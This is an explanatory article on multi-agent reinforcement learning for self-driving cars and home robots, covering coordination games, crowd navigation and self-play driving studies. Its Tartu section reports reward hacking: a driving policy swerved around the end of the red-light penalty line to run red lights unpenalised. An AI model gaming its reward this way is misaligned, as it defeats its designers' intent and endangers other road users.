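# Self-driving cars and home robots among people: what multi-agent reinforcement learning contributes to safety

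## What makes sharing a street or a kitchen with people hard for a machine?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs learn by trial and error at once, and each affects what the others experience. Engineers use it to prepare driverless cars, and to a lesser extent household robots, for places where people and other machines also move about and make choices. Safety in these places depends largely on coordination. A car can detect every vehicle around it and brake promptly, yet still collide with one because it and the human driver each acted on a wrong prediction about the other.

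Most of the difficulty shows up in two everyday situations. In the first, two cars approach each other on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass, and neither has right of way. One has to pull in while the other drives through. It hardly matters which, as long as they don't both do the same thing. In the second, a person and a robot in a kitchen reach for the same drawer at the same moment. One of them should wait, but nothing in the room determines which. People resolve such moments many times a day with a glance or a slight hesitation, mostly without noticing, but a machine needs a procedure for deciding whether to go or wait.

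### How a machine learns to act

That procedure is called a policy. It is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. An agent is anything that acts, such as a car, a robot or a simulated pedestrian. For a car, the observation might be the distances and relative speeds of nearby objects, and the action might be a steering angle and an acceleration. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but new special cases keep arising in busy traffic, so they often have a computer learn one.

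Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, set out its simplest form, behaviour cloning. The engineers collect N pairs, each made up of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that a human took in it. They then adjust the parameters θ of the policy π to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

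L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the human driver's. The sum doesn't include what happens next, so the policy scores well for matching the driver whether or not doing so gets the car safely down the street.

Reinforcement learning instead learns from the consequences of actions. The designer writes a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step, such as a small positive amount for progress and a large negative one for a crash. The agent tries actions, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those that bring more reward over time. Much of the skill lies in writing the reward, because it determines how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a given risk of collision, even if the designer never considered that trade-off.

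An agent that learns from crashes has to crash many times, so it trains in simulation, and the quality of the simulated traffic matters a lot. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular simulators typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. In a replay test, known as human replay, the recorded driver follows the same path whatever the tested car does, and will not brake when the car cuts in or take a gap that the car leaves open.

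### Several learners at once

The standard mathematical model of agents acting together is the Markov game. Each state of the game is a complete description of the scene at one moment. At every step, each agent picks an action, and the agents' combined choices, called the joint action, determine the next state, possibly with some chance involved. Each agent then receives its own reward. For a state s and actions a₁ to aₙ, the game specifies the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) of moving to each next state s′ and a reward function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) for each agent i. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state and actions.

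Agents form a team if their rewards are all identical, and they are in a contest if one agent's gain is always another's loss. Traffic falls between the two, since both drivers lose in a crash but each would rather go first.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Christoph Killing, built a Markov game of the narrow street described above, which Killing explained to Tech Briefs, an engineering publication. Each simulated car could follow the lane, pull over or stop. Running out of time carried a small penalty, so that the cars would learn to pass each other, and a crash at speed carried a larger one. At the start of each run, the program gave each car a random "cooperativeness" value. At zero, the car's reward depended only on its own speed. A highly cooperative car scored equally well whichever of the two got through first.

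Neither car could observe the other's value. This is called partial observation, because the policy receives only part of the state, and the missing part may decide the outcome. Killing's policies also had no memory, so the team gave them several successive observations at once. Together, these show whether the oncoming car is slowing down, and from that the network can learn to estimate how willing its driver is to wait. Real cars also have no direct access to other people's intentions or planned manoeuvres, as Rahmani and colleagues note, and have to infer them from movement, context and the traffic rules.

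Training several agents together also makes old experience less reliable, because each agent is part of the others' environment and keeps changing as it learns. A single learner avoids this problem because its environment responds to a given action in the same way throughout training. Suppose car A learns that car B usually pulls over, so A's policy shifts towards driving through. B's policy may have made the same shift over the same period, for the same reason, and both cars now drive into the gap based on evidence that was accurate when they gathered it. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Killing's team reduced the problem by training with a network that used the full state to estimate how good each action was, while the policy that drove the car used only local observations.

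The resulting cars got past each other in more than 99% of simulated runs, but the same policy drove both cars and no person took part. One of the next steps Killing named was a trial against human drivers.

### The narrow street as a game

In its simplest form, sharing a street is a game in which two cars each make one move, choosing at the same instant whether to go or yield. The table gives car A's score first and car B's second. The numbers are illustrative.

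| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither car can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. If A goes and B yields, yielding too would lower A's score from 1 to −1, and going too would lower B's from 0 to −100. The same is true with the roles reversed. Both cars yielding is not stable, because either could raise its score from −1 to 1 by going while the other yields.

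Each of the two stable outcomes can serve as a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and works only if the others follow it too. Either "the car travelling uphill goes first" or the opposite rule would work. But suppose a car that has learned the first rule meets a driver who follows the second. If the car is travelling uphill, both will go and they will crash, and if it is travelling downhill, both will wait.

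The two sides may also prefer different conventions. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a lane change as a situation in which both drivers want to avoid a collision, but each prefers a different equilibrium. In its experiment, human participants took one role and an automated car took the other. When the car was changing lanes, it began a gradual manoeuvre. If the participant did not yield, the car either switched to a faster, more aggressive path or gave up and merged behind.

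What happens with no convention at all? If nothing distinguishes the two cars, a rule that both follow has to treat them alike, and the only equilibrium of that kind involves chance. Say that the other car goes with probability p. Then the expected scores are:

- for going: −100p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 101p
- for yielding: 0p − 1(1 − p) = p − 1

A driver will mix going and waiting only if both have the same expected score. Setting 1 − 101p equal to p − 1 gives 102p = 2, so each car goes with probability p = 1/51, a little under 2%. Both cars wait with probability (50/51)², about 96%, and crash with probability (1/51)², about 0.04%. In the remaining 4% or so of meetings, one car gets through. The average score is −0.98 each, barely better than the −1 they would get if both always waited. With a shared convention, they would earn one point between them at every meeting.

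The same figure is also a confidence threshold. A driver should go only if the chance that the other car goes is below 1/51, so the driver must be more than 98% sure that the other car will yield. A policy that is only 95% sure should wait. If the oncoming car has made the same estimate, it waits too, and each has overestimated the chance that the other would go.

A safety engineer might naturally raise the crash penalty, which reduces collisions but causes more standoffs. With a penalty of C instead of 100, each car goes with equilibrium probability 2/(C + 2). At C = 1,000, each car goes once in 501 meetings, so crashes fall to about four in a million meetings and both cars wait in 99.6% of them. No value of C gets the cars to take turns. Killing made the same point in saying that two vehicles that optimize only for safety will both pull over.

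Real encounters last several seconds, so one car can edge forward or hang back and the other can respond. Killing's policy learned to go when the other car slowed and to wait when it pressed on. Pairs still had trouble when both cars were aggressive or both were very passive. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested the idea on a real vehicle in a real narrow lane, using a planner that adjusted how assertively it drove during the encounter. This planner finished sooner than one that looked a fixed time ahead, mainly because it hesitated less. The road test shows that the method can run on a physical car but gives little indication of how often it would fail.

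A driverless car that stops on a public street can block other people. In December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two driverless taxis run by Waymo touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn in a dead-end street. They stopped, blocking a third Waymo coming downhill and a resident trying to leave his garage. The contact seems to have caused this standoff, rather than each car yielding to the other. One San Francisco resident complained to the station of being stuck behind such jams for 10 to 15 minutes.

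### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck among people who would let it pass. Robots have traditionally predicted where each nearby person will walk, then looked for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. Predictions grow less certain the further ahead they reach, so the area each person is likely to occupy grows too. In a busy room these areas soon merge, and the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then halts or takes a pointless detour. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

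Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction, which much earlier work had pursued, does not address the cause of the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of a group walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. If the robot's software knew each person's future path exactly, there would still be no gap in the line, and the robot would have to go all the way around, even if the people would have moved apart for it. In one trial in a cafeteria, a robot that planned this way ran into the wall while trying to make way. The tracks of the people around it showed them slipping between one another.

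The argument also has a mathematical form, which Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, reproduce. Let J be the cost of a path, counting both delay and danger. A planner that has to commit itself before it sees what people do can never, on average, beat one that sees everyone's future path first and then picks the best response:

minimum over paths of E[J] ≥ E[minimum over paths of J]

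The right-hand side is the cost under perfect foresight. If the crowd is dense enough and ignores the robot, that cost is prohibitive, and better forecasting cannot bring the left-hand side below it. The problem must therefore be the assumption that people ignore the robot.

Pedestrians make room for one another by each bending their path a little, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. They propose modelling the robot as one more member of the crowd, with a single probability distribution over everyone's paths, including the robot's. The model can then assign a high probability to a gap that has not opened yet. Their 2010 test of this idea used recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, so nobody in it could react to a robot.

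The later cafeteria experiment involved real people. Trautman ran a robot through a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime 488 times, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. A planner without a model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while the best planner with such a model was unsafe in 19% of 108. Part of this gap arose because the cooperative planner met fewer dense crowds. Applying its failure rate at each level of crowding to the crowds the other planner faced raises its 19% to roughly 32%, which is still about half the other planner's rate. In the densest crowds, above 0.8 people per square metre, every planner failed consistently, and people steering the robot by remote control also found those crowds extremely hard to navigate.

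In dense crowds, people also block the robot's view of the landmarks it uses to work out where it is. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) addresses both this problem and the first.

Learning alone does not remove the difficulty. In simulated tests by Trautman and Patel, one planner trained by reinforcement learning froze, and another kept moving but collided too often for them to consider using it around people. They think such simulations can rule a planner out but cannot show that one will work.

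### When people react to the plan

The two-stage method fails on the road for the same reason. It predicts the other driver's path before the car has chosen its plan, so it treats that path as fixed. Once the car moves, the driver responds, and the prediction is out of date. A car waiting to merge may find no gap in the predicted traffic, although a driver would have slowed down on seeing it start to move over. Or it may move into a predicted gap that the driver behind then speeds up to close.

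Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues gave an early and influential statement of the problem in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They wrote that cars that predict other drivers and then keep out of their way tend to drive defensively and to be hard for others to read. Their method instead accounts for how a human driver will react to the car's own actions. It models the driver as approximately maximising a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the lane boundaries (Sadigh, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). The weights are learned from people's behaviour in a driving simulator through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to the reward that would account for them. For each candidate plan, the software computes the driver's best response,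 then selects the plan that scores highest on the car's own reward given that response.

This produced some recognisable driving, although nobody had programmed any signals. The car merged in front of a person to make them slow down. At a junction it backed up slightly, which prompted the other driver to go first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added actions to gather information, such as inching forward to find out whether the other driver was attentive or in a hurry. Studies with human users supported the approach, and it was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle.

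The narrow street shows a drawback of this method, which casts the car as leader and the person as follower. The leader always goes, because the follower's best reply is then to yield, and the leader gets its point. The deadlock disappears only because the car has claimed the right of way. If the person has not noticed, or does not accept the role of follower, the result is the −100. Sadigh's system made some allowance for this by calling off a merge when the other driver appeared distracted. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) nevertheless observed that such game-theoretic planners were starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposed adding courtesy towards the human driver to what the car optimises. Trautman and Patel object on similar grounds to any model in which the crowd gives way to the robot, since it assumes that the robot can control the crowd.

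A machine will be overcautious if it ignores how people react to it, and too aggressive if it relies too heavily on them to adapt. It needs an accurate estimate of how far each person will adapt, while that person is also forming expectations of the machine. Multi-agent training is attractive because it lets policies practise this mutual adjustment millions of times, but the value of this practice depends on whether the simulated partners adjust as people do.

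### Roads and homes

Sadigh lists service robots in the home beside driverless cars as machines that have to interact with people, and the kitchen drawer has the same structure as the narrow street. But the conditions differ a good deal, starting with speed. A household robot moves at walking pace or slower. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second and has nearly 200 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as a robot moving at one metre a second. A home robot can usually stop without doing harm, unless it is carrying a hot pan or supporting someone who is getting out of a chair.

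If the penalty for bumping hands at the drawer drops from 100 to 5 and the other scores stay the same, each side reaches with probability 2/7. Both hold back in about half of all encounters, and they collide in about 8%. The lower penalty leads to less freezing and more bumping, which is tolerable for a healthy adult but much less so for someone frail.

Roads also have written rules. Signs, lane markings and priority at junctions settle most encounters before any negotiation starts, and the narrow street is awkward because those rules don't cover it. Kitchens have no written rules, and who may interrupt whom, or which cupboard is off limits while dinner is cooking, varies between households and often from hour to hour.

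Roads and homes also differ in whether touch is acceptable. On the road any contact is a failure, so a designer can penalise all of it. A home robot may have to hand over a cup or steady an arm, so its designer has to distinguish welcome from unwelcome touch in the reward, which is harder to specify.

A self-driving car encounters strangers for a few seconds each, so it has to rely on habits that the whole town shares. A home robot sees the same few people every day and can develop private conventions with them, for example about how to use a kitchen drawer, but a visiting grandchild won't know these conventions.

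## How does a driving policy learn from copies of itself?

Self-play means training a policy among present or past copies of itself. It became famous through Go and chess programs that reached a superhuman standard by playing against themselves, without learning from human games. In driving, self-play is attractive because the copies react to the policy, take very little compute to run, and improve whenever the policy does. Drivers replayed from recordings don't react, and hand-written driver models react only in the ways their programmers thought of.

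Most later work builds on a demonstration from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, without showing it any human driving.

### A town full of one driver

Gigaflow begins each simulated world by placing between one and 150 road users on a map, at random positions and facing random directions. Each gets a random destination and up to three waypoints along the way. The traffic is unscripted, so a jam forms at a roundabout only because many cars happen to need it at once. The maps are eight synthetic towns with 136 km of road in total, which the software stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants.

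One small neural network, with about three million adjustable numbers, controls every road user. Every 0.3 seconds it receives a description of the situation from one road user's point of view: its own speed and steering, nearby lanes and road edges, traffic lights, the next waypoint, and the position, size, heading and velocity of up to 20 other road users within 200 metres. It then picks one of 12 actions, each of which changes the forward and sideways acceleration by a set amount. It has no memory and no information about the others' destinations.

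Identical copies would make poor practice partners, so Gigaflow varies their bodies and their temperaments. A road user can be anything from 0.8 to 7 metres long, and the smallest ones stand in for pedestrians. Temperament comes from the reward, which adds up nine terms. Among them are a bonus for reaching a waypoint and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh manoeuvres, reversing and crossing a stop line on red. The collision term for a car moving at v metres per second is:

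R = −(α + 0.1v)

At the start of each run, the program draws a separate α between 0 and 3 for every road user. The reward for reaching a waypoint is 1, while the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second ranges from 1 for the most reckless driver to 4 for the most careful. Similar draws determine how much weight each driver's reward gives to red lights, comfort and staying in the middle of the lane.

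Each road user receives its own weights as an input, but not anyone else's. Killing's cars on the narrow street each had one hidden number, their cooperativeness, while a Gigaflow car has about a dozen. The policy therefore has to cope with neighbours whose style it can't know. It also learns to drive in any of these styles itself, so an engineer can later choose a cautious one without retraining it.

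Up to 5% of the road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at arbitrary moments. The software excludes these road users' experience from the training data, so the policy learns to handle them without learning to drive like them.

### Proximal policy optimisation

The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017. In each round, all the road users drive for 128 steps, about 38 seconds, while the computer stores each one's observations, actions and rewards. A second network, the critic, then estimates how much reward was still to come at each moment. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, here 0.999, so a reward about three and a half minutes ahead counts half as much as an immediate one.

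By comparing the critic's estimates before and after an action, the algorithm works out the action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected. In its simplest form, with r for the reward received and V for the critic's estimate, this is:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic values the approach to a junction at 2.0. The car waits for a crossing van, receives no reward, and reaches a situation the critic values at 2.3. The advantage is 0.999 × 2.3 − 2.0, or about 0.3, so waiting should become more likely. Gigaflow averages such comparisons over several steps to make them steadier.

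How much more likely should it become? Let ρ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts the network to maximise the average, over all the stored samples, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. If the old policy waited half the time, raising that to 60% earns full credit and raising it further earns nothing extra. For an action that turned out badly, the credit for making it rarer stops at 40%. The algorithm goes through the data three times, throws it away, and sends everyone out driving again.

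Keeping each policy update small helps any learner, because experience gathered under one policy is less useful for training a very different one. In self-play, small updates also reduce the non-stationarity described earlier, because every other agent on the road runs the same network and changes with it.

The policy also learns little from most of its driving. As training goes on, more and more samples come from cars driving along a straight road, where the critic predicts the outcome almost exactly and the advantage is close to zero. Gigaflow discards every sample whose advantage is smaller than 1% of the recent maximum. This removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed, from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had expected the filter only to speed up training, but a policy trained without it also ended up driving worse, failing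 to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

### What a trillion steps produced

A full training run takes one trillion steps, in which the road users together cover 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The run takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

Some skills appeared only late in training. One diagnostic scene blocks all but one lane of a multi-lane road, so every car has to merge. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, they all merged reliably, although the reward has no term for merging.

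The Apple team then ran the finished policy on three standard tests. CARLA is a simulator with routes of one to three kilometres and hand-designed hazards. nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded street scenes and run for roughly 8 to 15 seconds. On three sets of CARLA routes, Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, while the best specialised program scored 90, 92 and 83 in the same set-up. On nuPlan, Gigaflow scored 93.8 against 92.2 for the previous best. On Waymax, it scored 99.2 against 94.3 on a combined score that the team devised because Waymax has none. One policy beat programs tuned for each test separately, though it trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps.

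No person reacted to the policy in the nuPlan or Waymax tests, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the results as driving among human drivers. The recordings supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths. The other cars' speeds came from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. Pedestrians in nuPlan repeated their recorded tracks.

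The team also went through the collisions one by one. nuPlan produced 15 in 1,118 scenes. In nine of them the scene began in an impossible state, or sensor noise made an object appear inside the car. In four, a pedestrian on a fixed track walked into the car while it was stationary or taking evasive action, and in the last two another vehicle ran a red light. Waymax produced 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes:

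- about 104 came from the other cars' behaviour, such as swerving straight into the tested car
- about 78 had already begun when the scene started
- five were at-fault collisions that the policy could have avoided

The team judged its own policy here, but it published videos of every case. Its reading is also supported by Waymax's replays of what the human drivers did, which register a collision in 0.61% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The human drivers did not really crash in all of those nearly 300 scenes, so many of the recorded collisions must be errors in the data.

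### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow's most widely repeated result comes from a long test inside its own simulator, where the policy drove on average more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years without a break, before it hit anything or left the road. The paper then gives human figures "for reference": one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. These figures do not show that Gigaflow is between 4 and 120 times safer than a person, although those are roughly the ratios between them.

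The main reason is that all 50 cars in each test world ran the same policy, and the team had set every one of them to the most careful end of the scale, with α at its maximum of 3. Human drivers, by contrast, share the road with people who are drunk, late or looking at a phone. The copies had also learned their habits from one another, so their conventions were very unlikely to clash.

Conditions were favourable in other ways too. The simulator gave the cars exact positions, so they didn't depend on cameras or other sensors that could miss something. For this test the team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, raised the rate of decisions from about three to 15 per second, and made each vehicle look 10 cm larger on each side, which left a margin for error. The policy had also trained in the same towns. The top speed was 72 km/h, and the cars averaged only about 20 km/h (3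 million km in 17.5 years), whereas the American figure includes motorway driving.

One difference makes Gigaflow look worse in this comparison: its count includes every touch and every wheel off the road, and drivers don't call the police for most of those. Even the two human figures differ by a factor of 33, because they are counts of different events in different places.

The Waymax result gives a better idea of how much a policy's collision rate depends on the cars around it. Its 44,097 scenes of eight seconds add up to 98 hours of driving, so five avoidable collisions is about one every 20 hours, compared with 17.5 years among copies. The comparison is rough, because the Waymax scenes concentrate on busy moments, and faulty data or odd behaviour by the other cars contributed to some of the five. But the gap is nearly four orders of magnitude, and it appeared as soon as the policy drove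 among cars that weren't copies of it, even very simple ones. The 3 million km do show that the simulated traffic can run for a very long time without breaking down, which is useful to anyone who wants a lively simulator. The Apple team says that claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such policies to it.

### A second attempt, in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried Gigaflow's recipe at the University of Tartu in Estonia, aiming to eventually drive a real car around the city. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They trained two networks: Deep Sets, which combines each group of nearby objects into a single summary, and a Transformer, which can relate every object to every other. Both performed far worse than Gigaflow.

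| Score out of 100 | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The Tartu replication was inexact, and its differences from Apple's work could explain part of the gap. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size. Training on one graphics processor gave them 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, and none of it was on a CARLA map. The scores therefore don't refute Apple's result, but they show that the method is not robust to being scaled down and moved to another town.

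On CARLA, the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules, and some by taking wrong turns or getting stuck. It sometimes got stuck in the same way as on the narrow street. The car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither acted to end the standoff.

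The red lights led to a clear case of reward hacking, in which a policy gains a reward or escapes a penalty in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that touched it. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swing onto the wrong side of the road, drive around the end of the line and go through the junction on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this trick. The rest came from a mismatch in the rules, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line legally but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes. Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations with what seems to be a very similar reward, and the Tartu team could not explain the difference.

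Gigaflow's designers had anticipated a milder version of the problem. Because PPO discounts later rewards, a policy facing a long enough red light gains more by running it and taking the penalty than by waiting. They therefore capped red lights in training at ten seconds, so that waiting always earned more reward, and found that the policy also waited at longer ones.

The policy ran stop signs in CARLA because it had not been trained to stop at them. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common there, so the team treated all of these lines as yield signs and set no penalty for driving over them. In 62% of the 117 violations that the team watched, there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

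A further experiment tested whether the policy used the stop lines. The team set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road, both driven by the policy, would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of cases. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies had found their own way to decide who goes first, and it had almost nothing to do with the law. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, and in a large share of these encounters it would not.

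The policy stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%.

The Tartu training data are also relevant to the 3 million km figure. As in Gigaflow, each car drew a random weight for its collision penalty, here between 0 and 1. Pairs in which at least one car had a weight below 0.1 would be expected to make up 19% of all pairs, but they accounted for 49% of collisions. The other car's weight made little difference, so careful driving by one car gives limited protection against a careless one. A test with only careful drivers therefore leaves out the largest source of crashes. Sisask and colleagues consider their own policies too prone to collisions and rule-breaking for real traffic. They suggest longer training, larger networks,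 more explicit rewards for obeying the traffic code, and perhaps some human driving data.

### One learner or many?

Neither study shows that self-play itself made the difference. Gigaflow also had fast simulation, heavy randomisation and an enormous amount of practice, and a single car learning among programmed traffic could have all of these. *DriveZero* (2026), by Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi, compared the two kinds of training.

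The main policy, DriveRL, trained without self-play, controlling one car in scenes taken from nuPlan recordings. In half of the simulated worlds the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and in the other half they followed the Intelligent Driver Model. In the self-play version, the same policy also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. DriveRL averaged 93.01 across six nuPlan tests, and the four self-play variants averaged 92.24, 92.29, 92.40 and 93.11. The best variant scored higher than DriveRL on three tests and lower on the other three, and choosing the best of four slightly favors self-play in this comparison. On the one nuPlan test also used to evaluate Gigaflow, DriveRL scored 94.25 and Gigaflow scored 93.8.

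The self-play version had twice as many updates but a quarter as many worlds in each, so it saw half as many simulated scenes overall. However, each scene contained several learners instead of one, so it is hard to say which version the unequal training favoured.

The test itself is a bigger limitation. The other cars in nuPlan either replay a recording or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the same two kinds of traffic that DriveRL had practised with. A policy that had learned to negotiate would have no one to negotiate with. The Xiaomi team gives this explanation itself, and it is plausible. A good score on nuPlan, including Gigaflow's, is therefore weak evidence of skill with people. The comparison does show that self-play is not necessary for such a score.

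The same work shows how a benchmark can conflict with safety. nuPlan's score does not account for red lights. In a separate experiment, the team added a penalty for running them, and the share of scenes in which the policy ran a light that the human driver had obeyed fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. But all six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The version of DriveRL with the headline results had no such penalty.

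### Learning from images

All the policies described so far received a list of objects with exact positions and speeds, including objects that a parked van would hide from a real car. Researchers call this information privileged because no sensor on a vehicle could supply it. Three projects from 2026 try to make the input used in self-play more like what a camera captures.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws a simple view from each car, with boxes for vehicles and strips for lane markings. Reinforcement learning directly from these pictures was too slow for the large networks they wanted to use, so they first trained a small teacher policy by self-play from privileged information, much as in Gigaflow. A student policy then drove every car in the scene using only the pictures, and at each moment the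 teacher supplied the path it would have taken from there. Because the student did the driving, it received corrections for its own mistakes, which a policy trained on recordings never does. In a trial with a smaller network, this method needed roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. Finally, the team retrained the student's image-processing layers on real camera pictures and left the path-planning part unchanged.

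They also ran the comparison that nuPlan could not settle on HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images reconstructed from recorded drives. A student that had driven all the cars in training scored 33.2 out of 100. One that had driven a single car among recorded traffic scored 30.1, and one that had only imitated the teacher scored 18.6. Practising among copies instead of recorded traffic therefore added 3.1 points here, much less than the 11.5 points that practising in recorded traffic added over imitation alone. The copies helped in the easy and medium scenes but made no difference in the extreme ones, and in the hard ones the single-car student scored two points higher.

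The strongest Gigapixel self-play policy scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. In the extreme scenes, where other cars actively try to cause a crash, it scored lower, 21.6 against 32.5. The imitating policy tended to drive fast and outran the attacking cars, while the self-play policy gave way to them and often got stuck. But collision speed would matter more than the score to someone hit by the car, and the self-play policy collided at 1.95 metres per second on average, compared with 5.27 for the imitating policy. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the car had about a seventh of the energy at the lower speed.

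A privileged teacher may brake for a child behind a parked van, and a student that sees only the van must then learn to brake without a visible reason. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dropping the teacher and training the policy directly on images with PPO. Their simulator, built at the car-parts maker Valeo, is fast enough for this, drawing up to two million images per second on one processor. The policy drove about 35 million km in training, with walls added to block its view, and learned to slow down where it could not see far and speed up again once it could see that the road was clear. Yin and colleagues report that it drives nearly as well as a version with privileged information, and better than such versions on street layouts taken from real recordings. The images are still computer drawings, and the team leaves the move to real camera images for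 future work.

In a third approach, TerraTransfer (Yin et al., 2026) trains an image network to produce the same internal representation of a scene that a privileged self-play policy uses, so that the policy can drive from images.

### Generated scenes and trucks

Randomness alone rarely produces roadworks or a pile-up. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the simulation company Applied Intuition point out that Gigaflow's worlds contained only moving copies of the policy and generic stationary boxes, on variants of a few artificial maps. TerraZero uses real street maps from several cities and adds generated hazards, such as crashed vehicles, construction zones, badly parked cars and people crossing where they shouldn't. It also includes programmed road users alongside the learning ones, so the policy doesn't practise only with itself.

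Wu and colleagues report that one policy trained this way, without any human driving data, came first on both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes. It also drove on the left in cities where people do, without being given examples, helped by the simulator's penalty for driving against the direction of the lane. The InterPlan result is more relevant to safety because it covers situations that ordinary recordings seldom contain.

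A policy that trains among copies of itself learns how those copies can move, which is a problem for trucks because they move differently. In training, Gigaflow gave every road user the same model of motion and a length of at most 7 metres. When testing the finished policy, it represented a truck with a trailer as two smaller boxes joined together. TerraZero gives trucks a separate model that includes the sideways forces on their tyres, so cars in training can meet vehicles that corner like trucks, and the policy can learn to drive a truck. A truck policy for motorways would also need practice at higher speeds than the 72 km/h of Gigaflow's long test. Three of the people behind Gigapixel work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, but its tests use recordings from cars.

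### From the simulator to the street

The published results for Gigaflow, the Tartu policies, Gigapixel, Pictura and TerraZero come from simulators and benchmarks. Xiaomi also put DriveRL on a small fleet of vehicles in real traffic. The team chose the self-play version, even though it had shown no consistent advantage on nuPlan. They reasoned that programmed and replayed traffic does not respond as real drivers do, and that copies of the policy respond more like them. They retrained it on scenes from their own recordings and mixed in the flawed output of real sensors. On the road, separate software detected the surrounding vehicles and mapped the lanes, and the policy decided how to move. The camera-only planner that gives *DriveZero* its name did not control the vehicles.

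The evidence from this trial is a filmed demonstration on a crowded city street. *DriveZero* does not report the distance driven or how often a safety driver had to step in, and it does not compare the policy with the version that learned alone. The trial shows that a policy trained among its own copies can steer a real car through dense traffic, but not how often it would fail.

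## Why do agents that work well with their own copies fail with strangers?

If the narrow street is on a hill, two towns that train their cars separately by self-play could end up with different rules. Cars in one town might learn that the car travelling uphill goes first, while cars in the other learn that the first to reach the gap does. Each rule always picks exactly one car, so cars from the same town don't crash or wait needlessly. But when cars from different towns meet, their rules can pick different cars, and then either both go or both wait.

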